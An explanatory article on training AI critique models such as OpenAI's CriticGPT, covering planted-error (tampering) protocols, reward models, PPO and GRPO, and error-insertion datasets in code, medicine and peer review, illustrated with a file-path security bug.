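# Training critique models with inserted errors and reinforcement learning

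## What is a critique model, and why is it hard to train one?

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer and describes in writing what is wrong with the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model, the answering model. The critique's reader may be a person grading the answer, a programmer about to accept code, or the answering model itself, which can then revise its answer.

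Interest in critics grew out of the problem of scalable oversight. Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their outputs, and those judgements become less reliable as the outputs exceed the graders' expertise. A critic might help because checking a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained reviewer that automatically checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and, by October 2025, was also handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

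### An example: the file-access function

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic named CriticGPT. In one of their examples, ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the opened file, but only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function converts the path to an absolute one and checks it with `startswith("/safedir")`.

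That test compares characters without checking where a directory name ends. It correctly accepts "/safedir/notes.txt" and rejects "/etc/passwd", but it also accepts "/safedir_other/notes.txt" because the first eight characters match.

CriticGPT attached a comment to the faulty line, warning that a user could get around the check with a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) or a similarly named directory. It recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. The advice is good but incomplete, because that function would block access to "/safedir_other" but not access through a symbolic link.

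Here the request is the question, the function is the answer and the comments are the critique. The verdict is the critic's overall judgement of the answer, in this case "wrong". Some critics state it at the end, and others leave the reader to infer it.

CriticGPT also flagged that the function opens files only for reading and that printing error messages might leak internal details. McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated both problems. Critiques can include nitpicks, which are true but unimportant complaints, and hallucinated flaws, which are problems the answer does not have.

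### Judging an answer and explaining what is wrong with it

A critic has to tell whether the answer is right and write something useful about why. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, call these abilities discriminability and helpfulness. A critic can have one without the other. It might correctly judge the file function wrong but complain only about the read mode, which leaves the security hole in place. Another critic might give excellent advice on path checks, but give it just as often when the path checks are fine.

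The second failure is easy to underrate. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, model repeated rounds of critique and revision with two probabilities: $p_{cw}$, that a wrong answer becomes correct after a revision, and $p_{cc}$, that a correct answer stays correct. For what they call strong critiquing they assume 0.3 and 0.9. If 10% of the first answers are correct, one round brings the share to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%. Over many rounds the share settles at

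$$\frac{p_{cw}}{p_{cw} + (1 - p_{cc})},$$

which is 75% here. With their values for weak critiquing, 0.15 and 0.7, it settles at 33%. It follows from the formula that halving the rate at which revisions ruin correct answers raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the rate at which they repair wrong ones. A critic that cannot recognise a correct answer therefore pays heavily for it.

### The starting point: imitating human critics

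The direct way to train a critic is to have people write critiques and train a model to write similar ones. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, did this at OpenAI for topic-based summaries, which are short summaries of one aspect of a passage. They trained each model on a set of linked tasks. One passage in their data praises a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words reveal that he is a character in the game Minecraft. The question is where the story is set.

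| Task | Input → output | In the Minecraft example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | question → answer | "a medieval kingdom" | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | question, answer → does it have flaws? | yes | 31,279 |
| Critique | question, answer → critique | the answer omits that this is a video game | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | question, answer, critique → is the critique valid and helpful? | yes | 41,724 |
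| Refinement | question, answer, critique → new answer | a medieval kingdom in Minecraft | 14,323 |

The more than 2,000 passages were short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles. Contractors collected the data in rounds because they needed a model's answers before they could critique them, and a model's critiques before they could rate them. The training mix also included 19,194 critiques from earlier question-answering and summarisation tasks.

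The training method was supervised fine-tuning: show an already trained model examples of the desired output and adjust its weights so that it gives those outputs a higher probability. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a human-written critique $c$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)}\big[\log \pi_\phi(c \mid x, y)\big],$$

where $\pi_\phi(c \mid x,y)$ is the probability that the critic with weights $\phi$ gives to that exact text. Only the human-written words count towards the loss. The passage, the question and the answer serve as context.

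Because of this set-up, the model could not answer that nothing was wrong and had to produce a complaint even about a perfect summary. Saunders and colleagues relied on its separate critiqueability score to decide whether to ask for a critique at all.

Training by imitation produced a critic that helped people find flaws. Contractors working alone found something to criticise in 54% of model-written summaries, and those who saw eight model critiques did so in 78%, though minor flaws made up the largest part of the gain. In summaries that people had written to mislead, contractors found the intended flaw 27% of the time without the critic's help and 45% of the time with it.

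But the model's critiques were helpful considerably less often than human ones. Saunders and colleagues also note that a model trained this way is unlikely to produce a critique that no contractor would have written. This is a limitation because critique models are meant to notice what people overlook.

They also tested whether their models stated the flaws they could detect. A model wrote two summaries, and the experimenters picked one using either the model's own critiqueability score or people's ratings of how severe the flaws named in its critiques were. Choosing by the score worked better for summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. They interpret this to mean that the models detect problems they do not articulate. They also note that the score could reflect the writing style of contractors whose answers tend to be worse, which may explain part of the gap. On two other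 tasks, addition and multiple-choice reading comprehension, choosing by critiques worked better than choosing by the score.

### A critique has no answer key

Addition shows what critique training looks like when labels are easy to produce. Given 505579 + 900050 and the wrong answer 1505629, the right critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. A short program can write that critique or check it. Nobody can write such a program for the file function, where many comments would be acceptable and some wrong ones sound authoritative.

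People can grade critiques instead, but they disagree. Suppose one critique of the file function identifies the "/safedir_other" hole but also contains a false claim that the function crashes on every relative path, while another contains two minor complaints, both true. McAleese and colleagues use a similar dilemma to explain why a single quality score is too coarse. Their contractors often disagreed about which critique of ordinary low-rated code was better. In the summarisation work of Saunders and colleagues, people agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, and about as often when comparing the summaries themselves; chance agreement would be 50%. The case for critics assumes that a critique is easier to judge than the answer it discusses, and these figures don't support that assumption.

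Omissions are even harder for a grader to catch. A grader can check a false claim and reject it, but has no reason to mark down a critique for missing "/safedir_other" if the grader missed it too. The jump from 54% to 78% on summaries suggests that even careful, paid readers miss a lot on a task that takes them about ten minutes.

Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of a critique's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the answer's real flaws that the critique mentions. If CriticGPT's comment on `startswith` counts as correct and its two overstated comments count as false, its precision is one in three. If the overstated comments count as true but trivial, its precision is three in three. Its recall is complete if the list of real flaws contains only the prefix hole, but drops if we add a flaw that nobody has noticed yet. Measuring precision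 therefore requires judging every claim, while measuring recall requires a full list of flaws, which is missing for most answers.

The two pull against each other. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques catch more bugs and also contain more nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. How to strike the balance depends on who reads the result. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to maximise

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

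Suppose a real finding saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if its chance of being right is above about 21%. A comment about a typo that saves two minutes is never worth making, even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes five. The reviewer that programmers see is tuned to raise fewer false alarms, at somewhat lower recall. Automated checks used while training a code-writing model are tuned for higher recall instead, because a missed error there does more harm than a false alarm.

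### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning does away with the model critique. The critic writes a critique, some procedure returns a number, the reward, and training makes high-reward critiques more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the family of methods known as policy gradients to one line, here with a critique as the output:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y).$$

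The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The gradient term gives the direction to move the weights $\theta$ to make critique $c$ more probable, and $\Psi$ measures how good $c$ was. Training makes the critique more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Supervised fine-tuning is the special case in which a person wrote $c$ and $\Psi$ is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the critic generates its own critiques, which can include ones no contractor would have thought of.

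Most methods set $\Psi$ to the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of the critic's average reward on that answer. Subtracting this baseline makes the updates less noisy.

Rewards are imperfect, and a model trained hard on one can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual brake is a KL penalty. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

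where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average, over texts the current model writes, of the log of how much more probable it makes them than the frozen copy does. A larger $\beta$ keeps the critic closer to its starting point. Lambert notes that developers training models to reason on problems with checkable answers now often switch the penalty off, but Xi and colleagues keep it for their critic.

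Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the older of two algorithms that recur in critic training, and the one behind CriticGPT. It limits how far one batch of critiques can move the model. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) under the current weights, divided by its probability when the critic wrote it, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

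With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, PPO stops using that batch to raise its probability further. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts future reward at each token. Reinforcement learning textbooks often call the value model "the critic" too, but it does not write critiques.

Value models have trouble with critiques. Xie and colleagues found that theirs gave noisy estimates of critique quality and made training unstable, so they turned to group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced that algorithm, which drops the value model and compares several outputs for the same input. For a critic, it samples $G$ critiques of one answer, collects their rewards and sets

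$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the file function. One points out the "/safedir_other" hole and gets a reward of 1, and the other three discuss the read mode and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The successful critique gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the successful critique more probable and the others less probable.

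If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the critic learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all four succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent, and they are common when the critic almost never or almost always catches the flaw. A critic that catches a flaw one time in twenty will miss it in all four attempts about 81% of the time. If it catches the flaw half the time, only one group in eight is silent. *DAPO* (2025) discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of informative ones. With or without this step, a critic learns from answers whose flaws it catches only some of the time.

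GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of a successful output is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. One success in four gives 1.73, and one in 64 would give 7.9. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the algorithm gives this weight even when the success was luck. Critics have many chances to get lucky, since they can guess a correct verdict.

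### Four places to get the reward

Researchers still need a standard for what counts as a good critique. They have found four main sources for one, and they often combine them.

The first is a planted error. Someone takes a function with a sound path check, replaces the check with `startswith("/safedir")`, and records the change. A grader can use this record to determine whether the critique mentions the flaw, but not whether the critic's other claims are true.

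Human comparisons can account for more, including nitpicks, clarity and tone. People rank several critiques of the same answer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings so that it can score new critiques automatically. But its scores also reflect the graders' blind spots. CriticGPT's training combined comparisons with planted errors. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, the person who had inserted a bug then compared the critiques, so they could easily tell which ones had caught it.

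If we already know whether an answer is correct, we can score a critic's verdict without reading its reasoning. For example, if a test tries "/safedir_other/notes.txt" and the function opens the file, the answer is wrong, and a critic that says so earns a reward of 1. Mathematics problems with known results work the same way. This reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but a critic still earns all of it if it calls the function wrong solely because of its read mode and never mentions the path bug.

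If the critic is rewarded for successful corrections, the answering model revises its answer after reading the critique, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes the tests. Xie and colleagues chose this signal because it is easier to run a test suite than to measure directly how helpful a critique is. But the reward also depends on the answering model, which may fail to act on a good critique, or may fix the path check on its own after reading a useless one.

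## How do people plant known errors in a model's answers?

### Misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues had contractors write some summaries that were wrong on purpose and record what was wrong with them. They did this because contractors who saw the model's critiques reported more flaws in summaries, but might simply have become readier to accept complaints. Counting critiques could not rule this out, because the count would include misleading critiques of good summaries as well as valid critiques of bad ones.

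The same person wrote an honest summary and a misleading one for the same question. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take a reader a long time to notice. It could contradict something hard to find or only implied in the passage, or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The writer then recorded the "intended critique", usually one per summary, with a category such as accuracy or coverage and a severity from minor to critical.

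One passage covered the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. In the honest summary, the ministry prevents offences by "the police service and ministry staff". The misleading summary is identical except that "judges" replaces "police service". The intended critique was that the passage gives the ministry no jurisdiction over judges. A contractor working alone complained about two omissions but missed the swap, while another who saw the model's critiques caught it.

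The instructions called for flaws that were both subtle and severe, but not every writer managed this. The writer of the Azerbaijan summary rated the flaw as minor. Another writer's misleading answer to a question about asynchronous programming was "No answer", although the passage clearly discusses the subject.

After other contractors had criticised the summaries, the writers checked whether anyone had found the intended flaw and whether each of the other critiques was valid. Contractors with the model's help found the intended flaw more often. The share of critiques that the writers judged valid was about the same with help (71%) as without it (73%), while the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. This is decent evidence that the extra critiques identified real flaws, although the writers were judging criticism of their own work.

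Because they knew which summary in each pair was honest and which was misleading, Saunders and colleagues also used the pairs to test two ways for a model to pick the honest one. The first used the model's direct score for whether a summary has flaws. The second generated several critiques of each summary and used the helpfulness score of the best critique. The second method improved with more critiques but never matched the direct score.

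### OpenAI's tampering protocol

McAleese and colleagues made planted errors the main source of training data for their critic. They also switched to planting errors in answers that ChatGPT had already written. Their contractors edited these answers to add bugs, a procedure the researchers call tampering. Most of the code around each bug is therefore still a model's own, which is an advantage over using an existing collection of bugs from human programmers.

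The protocol runs as follows:

1. A contractor receives a programming request and ChatGPT's answer to it. The requests came almost entirely from OpenAI's ordinary training pipeline, and the researchers kept answers that were at least half Python by line count.
2. The contractor edits the code to introduce one or more subtle bugs.
3. For each bug, the contractor writes an explanation as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. This is the reference description.
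4. The contractor runs a critic on the altered code three times and checks that it misses each bug at least once.
5. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions.

In the last step, the contractor rates on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each critique includes each planted bug. The contractor also answers questions about severe problems the critique missed, nitpicks, hallucinated flaws, concision and overall quality. The researchers then train the reward model on the overall rankings. Contractors tended to rate their own gold critiques more generously than independent raters did, but sometimes preferred a model's critique to their own. When the researchers evaluated finished critics, they made sure nobody rated their own critique.

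The one-in-three rule is fairly lenient. If a critic catches a bug with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, the bug passes the check with probability

$$1 - q^3.$$

A bug that the critic catches half the time passes in 88% of cases, one that it catches 90% of the time passes in 27%, and one that it catches 99% of the time passes in 3%. The rule therefore mostly removes bugs that the critic catches almost every time. Those bugs are also the least useful for comparing critiques, since raters learn little from a bug that every critique mentions.

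McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, but they report that collecting bugs this way made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the research team and the critics to find. They updated the opposing critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors designed much of the training data to get past ChatGPT and much of the rest to get past an early CriticGPT. Without the updates, contractors would have kept writing bugs that the newer critic could already find easily.

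### One tamper from clean code to reference description

The "/safedir" bug in the file-access function was ChatGPT's own mistake. To see how a contractor could have planted it, suppose ChatGPT had written a sound version instead:

```python
def get_file_object(path):
    safe_dir = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
    file_path = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([file_path, safe_dir]) != safe_dir:
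        raise PermissionError("File is outside /safedir")
    return open(file_path)
```

`realpath` returns an absolute path and follows any symbolic links. The `commonpath` check rejects "/safedir_other/notes.txt" because that path shares only the root directory, "/", with "/safedir".

The contractor changes one line:

```python
    if not file_path.startswith(safe_dir):
```

This brings back the prefix bug, which a quick test with ordinary paths would not reveal. The contractor might write this reference description: "The prefix check also accepts sibling directories such as /safedir_other, so a caller can open files outside /safedir. Compare whole directory names with os.path.commonpath."

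The critic then tries three times to find the bug. Suppose it mentions sibling directories in one critique, complains in another that the function opens files only for reading, and in the last calls `startswith` insecure because of symbolic links. The last critique points to the right line but is wrong, because `realpath` has already followed the links. Only the critique about sibling directories matches the description of the bug, so the critic has missed it twice and the tamper passes.

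If the contractor had described the error only as "the path check is insecure", a rater could have given the complaint about links full marks. Including a failing input in the description makes this much less likely.

If the critic had found the bug all three times, the contractor would have needed a subtler one. They could have restored the `commonpath` line and replaced `realpath(path)` with `abspath(path)`, which produces an absolute path without following links. A link inside "/safedir" that leads to "/etc/passwd" would then pass the check. The check itself would look correct, so the critic would have to distinguish between two similarly named functions to find the bug.

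The reference description covers only what the contractor changed. ChatGPT's original answer may also have had bugs, and people who try to list every error in a text tend to miss some. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a check of DeFacto, an existing dataset with human explanations of factual errors in summaries. A language model proposed further errors and human annotators reviewed them, which raised the count from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto listed as factually consistent, 128 contained errors. A grader that treats such a record as complete will wrongly penalize a critic for reporting one of the missing errors. This is a good reason for the separate question on OpenAI's form about other severe problems.

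### Does tampering lead to better ratings and better critics?

Tampering is extra work, since contractors could simply rate critiques of ChatGPT's unaltered answers. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons against relying on that:

- Style influences which critique people prefer, so preference rates may overstate how good a critic is.
- Contractors may struggle to check obscure claims.
- Contractors may not notice important flaws that a critique leaves out.
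- Many answers have no severe flaw, which makes them less useful for improving a critic.

The worry about omissions has good support in the data. Contractors who reviewed tampered code from scratch caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT did. If raters have a reference description of the planted bug, they don't have to search for it themselves.

Raters also agree more when they have a description of the planted bug. They agreed considerably more often on whether a critique included that bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues also checked how often two contractors who had assessed the same pair of critiques preferred the same one overall, breaking ties at random. Agreement was significantly higher for tampered code with a reference description than for ordinary low-rated code.

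That comparison changes the code as well as whether raters see the description. Planted bugs were also more severe on average, which may make it easier for raters to agree on a critique that catches one. A cleaner experiment would give the same tampered code to two groups of raters and show the description to only one group. Raters can also agree without being accurate, because they can all overlook another bug while looking for the planted one. As for style, contractors rated their own gold critiques generously, which suggests that a known bug does not remove every bias from the overall score.

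The researchers also trained critics without tampering, using only comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both planted bugs and natural bugs that people had already caught. The first result is unsurprising, since they had not trained on planted bugs. The second is more informative, because natural bugs occur in unaltered code, so training on it should have been an advantage.

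McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was worse because contractors disagreed more in their ratings without reference descriptions, which made the reward model worse. This is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that unaltered answers contained too few severe bugs to learn from. The evidence is also weaker than for their main results, because GPT-4 judged these critics, following the human raters' procedure, and the researchers present no human evaluation of them. They also limit the finding to the amount of computation they had available.

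### Can a classifier spot the tampering?

A person who edits a model's code might leave traces, such as an odd variable name or a change of style. A critic could then do well by flagging whatever looks edited, which would be useless on unedited code.

McAleese and colleagues checked whether the bugs were trivial to detect by training language models to classify code as tampered with or not. The classifiers were trained on pairs of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a piece of code is good. The researchers added good and bad code from other sources to make the classifiers as accurate as possible. On a test with equal numbers of tampered and untampered examples, small models did poorly, and accuracy improved smoothly with model size.

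So the tampering left no trace obvious enough for a small model to use. The larger classifiers may have recognised either the bugs themselves or signs of human editing. Testing them on harmless human edits would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Saunders and colleagues had found signs that models detect problems they do not articulate, and McAleese and colleagues also wanted to use the classifiers to measure that gap for code. If a classifier captured everything the model could detect, any bug it caught and the critic missed would be one the critic could detect but did not articulate.

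But the classifiers' scores predicted the critics' performance poorly. Critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not enough to draw out the model's knowledge, and they left the gap between classifiers and critics to future work.

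Critics caught the bug 54% of the time in cases where the classifier was confident that tampered code was good. This also bears on the worry about traces, because critics that relied on the same signs of editing as the classifier should have failed in those cases too.

### Expert-made errors outside programming

A contractor can prove that a bug is real by giving an input that makes the program fail. Outside programming, researchers have had to find other ways to verify planted errors.

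*FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a group of datasets of questions and long solutions in which experts have marked the mistakes. One of them covers 191 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A version of GPT-4 drafted the solutions, and experts then rewrote the flawed ones where they could to make the errors subtler. Each flawed solution had to end in a wrong answer and be able to convince a non-expert who had time to search the internet and check the calculations.

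These experts wrote errors meant to fool a person, whereas OpenAI's contractors wrote bugs meant to fool a model. The experts' errors are therefore suited to testing whether a critic can help someone judge work beyond their own expertise. Requiring a wrong final answer guarantees that the error matters, but a critic that can already produce the right answer can then reject the solution without finding the faulty step. A fair test therefore has to check which step the critic identifies.

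A medical note may have no final answer to check. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had four medical students put errors into 244 real hospital notes. A student chose a medical term in the note and replaced it with a similar but wrong one. Software that did not use the note's text could suggest replacements, but the student made the final choice. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to justify it in writing.

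With this rule, a careful reader can establish the error from the note alone, but the errors were still not easy to find. Two doctors reviewed a mixture of these notes and others based on medical exam questions. About half of the notes in the mixture contained an error. One doctor correctly judged whether a note contained an error in 80% of cases, and the other did so in 72%.

Even experts can mislabel errors they planted themselves, so the labels need checking. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the medical notes in *MedErrBench* mostly from exam questions, in English, Chinese and Arabic. For each question, they kept the correct answer and one wrong option, then used language models to help write a version of the note around each. Practising clinicians contributed real cases for error types the exams did not cover. Two clinicians then reviewed every item. In the English test set, 7.5%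 of the items had the wrong label, most often because someone had confused "management" with "treatment". About 12% of the Arabic items had problems, including outdated clinical procedures.

Researchers can test a critic more strictly when they have both versions of a note. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) evaluates 15 language models on four datasets of paired notes that differ by a single sentence. The models could locate the text relevant to the error and still give both notes the same verdict. A model that always objects to the sentence that differs would look excellent if researchers tested it only on the altered notes. OpenAI's protocol also produces pairs, consisting of ChatGPT's original code and the tampered version, but the original may contain bugs too.

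In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a resident inserted up to seven errors into each of 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists decided by consensus which to keep. This left 397 errors, typically about four per report, and another 20 reports had none. A critic has to keep looking after it finds the first error, which is closer to ordinary reviewing than checking a note with exactly one error. But the reference description has to be longer, so it is more likely to leave something out.

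For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with the AI model Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy for current models, which is the problem OpenAI's one-in-three rule was meant to prevent. Deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure, produced harder errors. In the final version, the AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions.

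Deletions are also the hardest errors to describe fairly. Nothing left in the paper is false, so a grader has to decide whether the paper should have included the missing sentence. Litvak checked only some of the 100 errors by hand, and experts might dispute a few of them.

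## How do human comparisons of critiques become a reward?

A description of the planted bug helps people judge a critique, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every critique the critic writes, far more than people could read. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors compare a limited number of critiques and used a reward model to score the rest. They kept the method close to ChatGPT's to see how much the critique data contributed.

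### From ratings to a reward model

Contractors judged the three model critiques and their own gold critique side by side. The form did not say which was which, although they could presumably recognise their own words. They rated every critique on six questions:

| Question | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the known bug? | definitely missed | definitely included |
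| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | problems are missing | it mentions all of them |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | no | yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | no | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? | the worst | the best |

Contractors also wrote down their reasons, and a more experienced colleague reviewed a random sample of the work (14% of tasks for the median contractor).

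The reward model is trained only on the overall ranking, and the other ratings are used to evaluate finished critics. Contractors were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques, but each decided how to weigh, for example, a caught bug against two nitpicks. The reference description therefore affects the reward only through its influence on the contractor's overall judgement.

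A 5 for one answer's critique cannot be compared with a 5 for another's, because the overall question asks for a ranking among the four. So training uses pairs. McAleese and colleagues do not print their loss function, but the standard one for preference data is

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x, y, c^+) - r_\psi(x, y, c^-)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

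Here $r_\psi$ is the score from a reward model with weights $\psi$, $c^+$ is the critique the rater preferred and $c^-$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a rater prefers $c^+$. Four critiques ranked without ties give six $(c^+, c^-)$ pairs.

A contractor might prefer a critique of the file-access function that identifies the "/safedir_other" hole to one that criticizes the read mode. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5 respectively, it gives the contractor's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The reversed scores also change the weights more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.73 instead of 0.27.

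Adding ten points to the score of every critique of an answer doesn't change this loss, so a high score means only that a critique is better than other critiques of the same answer, not that it is good. The loss also doesn't depend on why the rater preferred a critique. A contractor who chose a critique because it found the bug produces the same training example as one who chose it because it sounded confident.

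McAleese and colleagues use the same S-shaped curve to report how critics compare. They give each critic an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have, and fit the scores so that the probability of raters preferring critic A to critic B is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 91 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-91/400}) \approx 62.8\%$, counting ties as half a win. These Elo scores summarise evaluations and play no part in training.

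Data collection ran for several months and covered many models. The training data contains roughly 13,000 answers and 45,000 model critiques, estimated by dividing total token counts by average lengths. In the part of the data that includes human critiques, human critiques average 126 tokens and model critiques average 310.

### Training CriticGPT and searching for fuller critiques

The reward model and the critic started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on all their critique comparisons, plus as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as their compute budget allowed, because this mix worked best on held-out critique comparisons. They then trained the critic with PPO on answers from the reward model's dataset.

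This made CriticGPT cautious. On natural bugs, its claims were much more precise than ChatGPT's, but it could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues attribute the lower comprehensiveness to this caution and to CriticGPT having been trained with less computation. Compared with a version of ChatGPT with a similar training budget, CriticGPT was both more precise and more comprehensive. The gold critiques may have contributed to the caution, since they were short and contractors tended to rate the ones they had written highly, but nobody has tested this.

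To get fuller critiques without retraining, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that runs when the critic is in use. They call it Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT's critiques consist of quotations from the answer, each followed by a comment, and the search exploits this format:

1. Start the critique with the marker that opens a quotation. The critic now has to quote part of the answer and say what is wrong with it. Sample four critiques this way.
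2. Keep the two with the highest reward-model scores.
3. Remove any closing paragraph that has no quotation, such as "these issues must be addressed". Add another opening marker to each critique and sample four continuations of each.
4. Repeat the selection and continuation until there have been four rounds of sampling.
5. From all the critiques of all rounds, choose the one that maximises

$$r_\psi(x, y, c) + \lambda h(c),$$

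where $h(c)$ is the number of quotations and $\lambda$ is a number the developers set.

The first round yields four candidates and each of the three later rounds yields eight, so the search compares $4 \times (2 \times 3 + 1) = 28$ critiques. All of them are critiques of the same answer, so their reward-model scores can be compared even though the scores have no absolute meaning.

The length term determines how readily the search accepts another comment. Suppose a critique of the file-access function has two quotations and scores 1.2, while a longer one has four quotations and scores 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 1.4 and 1.2, so the search picks the short critique. With $\lambda = 0.3$, they are 1.8 and 2.0, so it picks the long one. The totals are equal at $\lambda = 0.2$, where the two extra quotations add 0.4 and make up for the lower score. A high $\lambda$ leads to fewer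 missed bugs but more nitpicks and hallucinated flaws, because the search accepts comments that the reward model scores poorly.

McAleese and colleagues tried four values, at which the trained critic averaged two, three, four and five quotations per critique. Most of their results for CriticGPT use the setting that averaged four. They don't know which setting is best for producing training data, because finding out would mean training a separate assistant on critiques from each one, which they considered too expensive.

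The search also improved ChatGPT's critiques when it used the critique reward model, but ChatGPT never became as precise as CriticGPT, so choosing among 28 critiques did not replace training the critic to write better ones. Another limitation is that the search forces every candidate critique to include a quotation, and therefore to object to something. This is reasonable for answers with a known bug, but it guarantees a false alarm or a nitpick on a flawless answer.

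### What CriticGPT achieved in 2024

To test CriticGPT on natural bugs, McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down for a clear problem. Contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data wrote the competing human critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique, and could run the code and consult manuals. The people who compared the critiques had a description of the known bug.

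| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval extends only about one standard error on either side of the estimate. The usual 95% interval for the first result would run from roughly 58% to 67%, which still excludes 50%. On planted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

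The human critics were ordinary contractors, and McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models. They attribute the contractors' weaker performance mainly to writing fewer comments, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

The team result looks unimpressive if measured only by preference. Contractors in the teams started from CriticGPT's critique and often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. They contributed mostly by removing false claims, so the resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated flaws.

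McAleese and colleagues also trained critics of several sizes to see whether a larger model could replace the special training. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs. Extending the trend for ChatGPT, they estimated that it would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT used without the search procedure. They call this extrapolation naive, and it is based on planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on, so CriticGPT's advantage on natural bugs could be much smaller.

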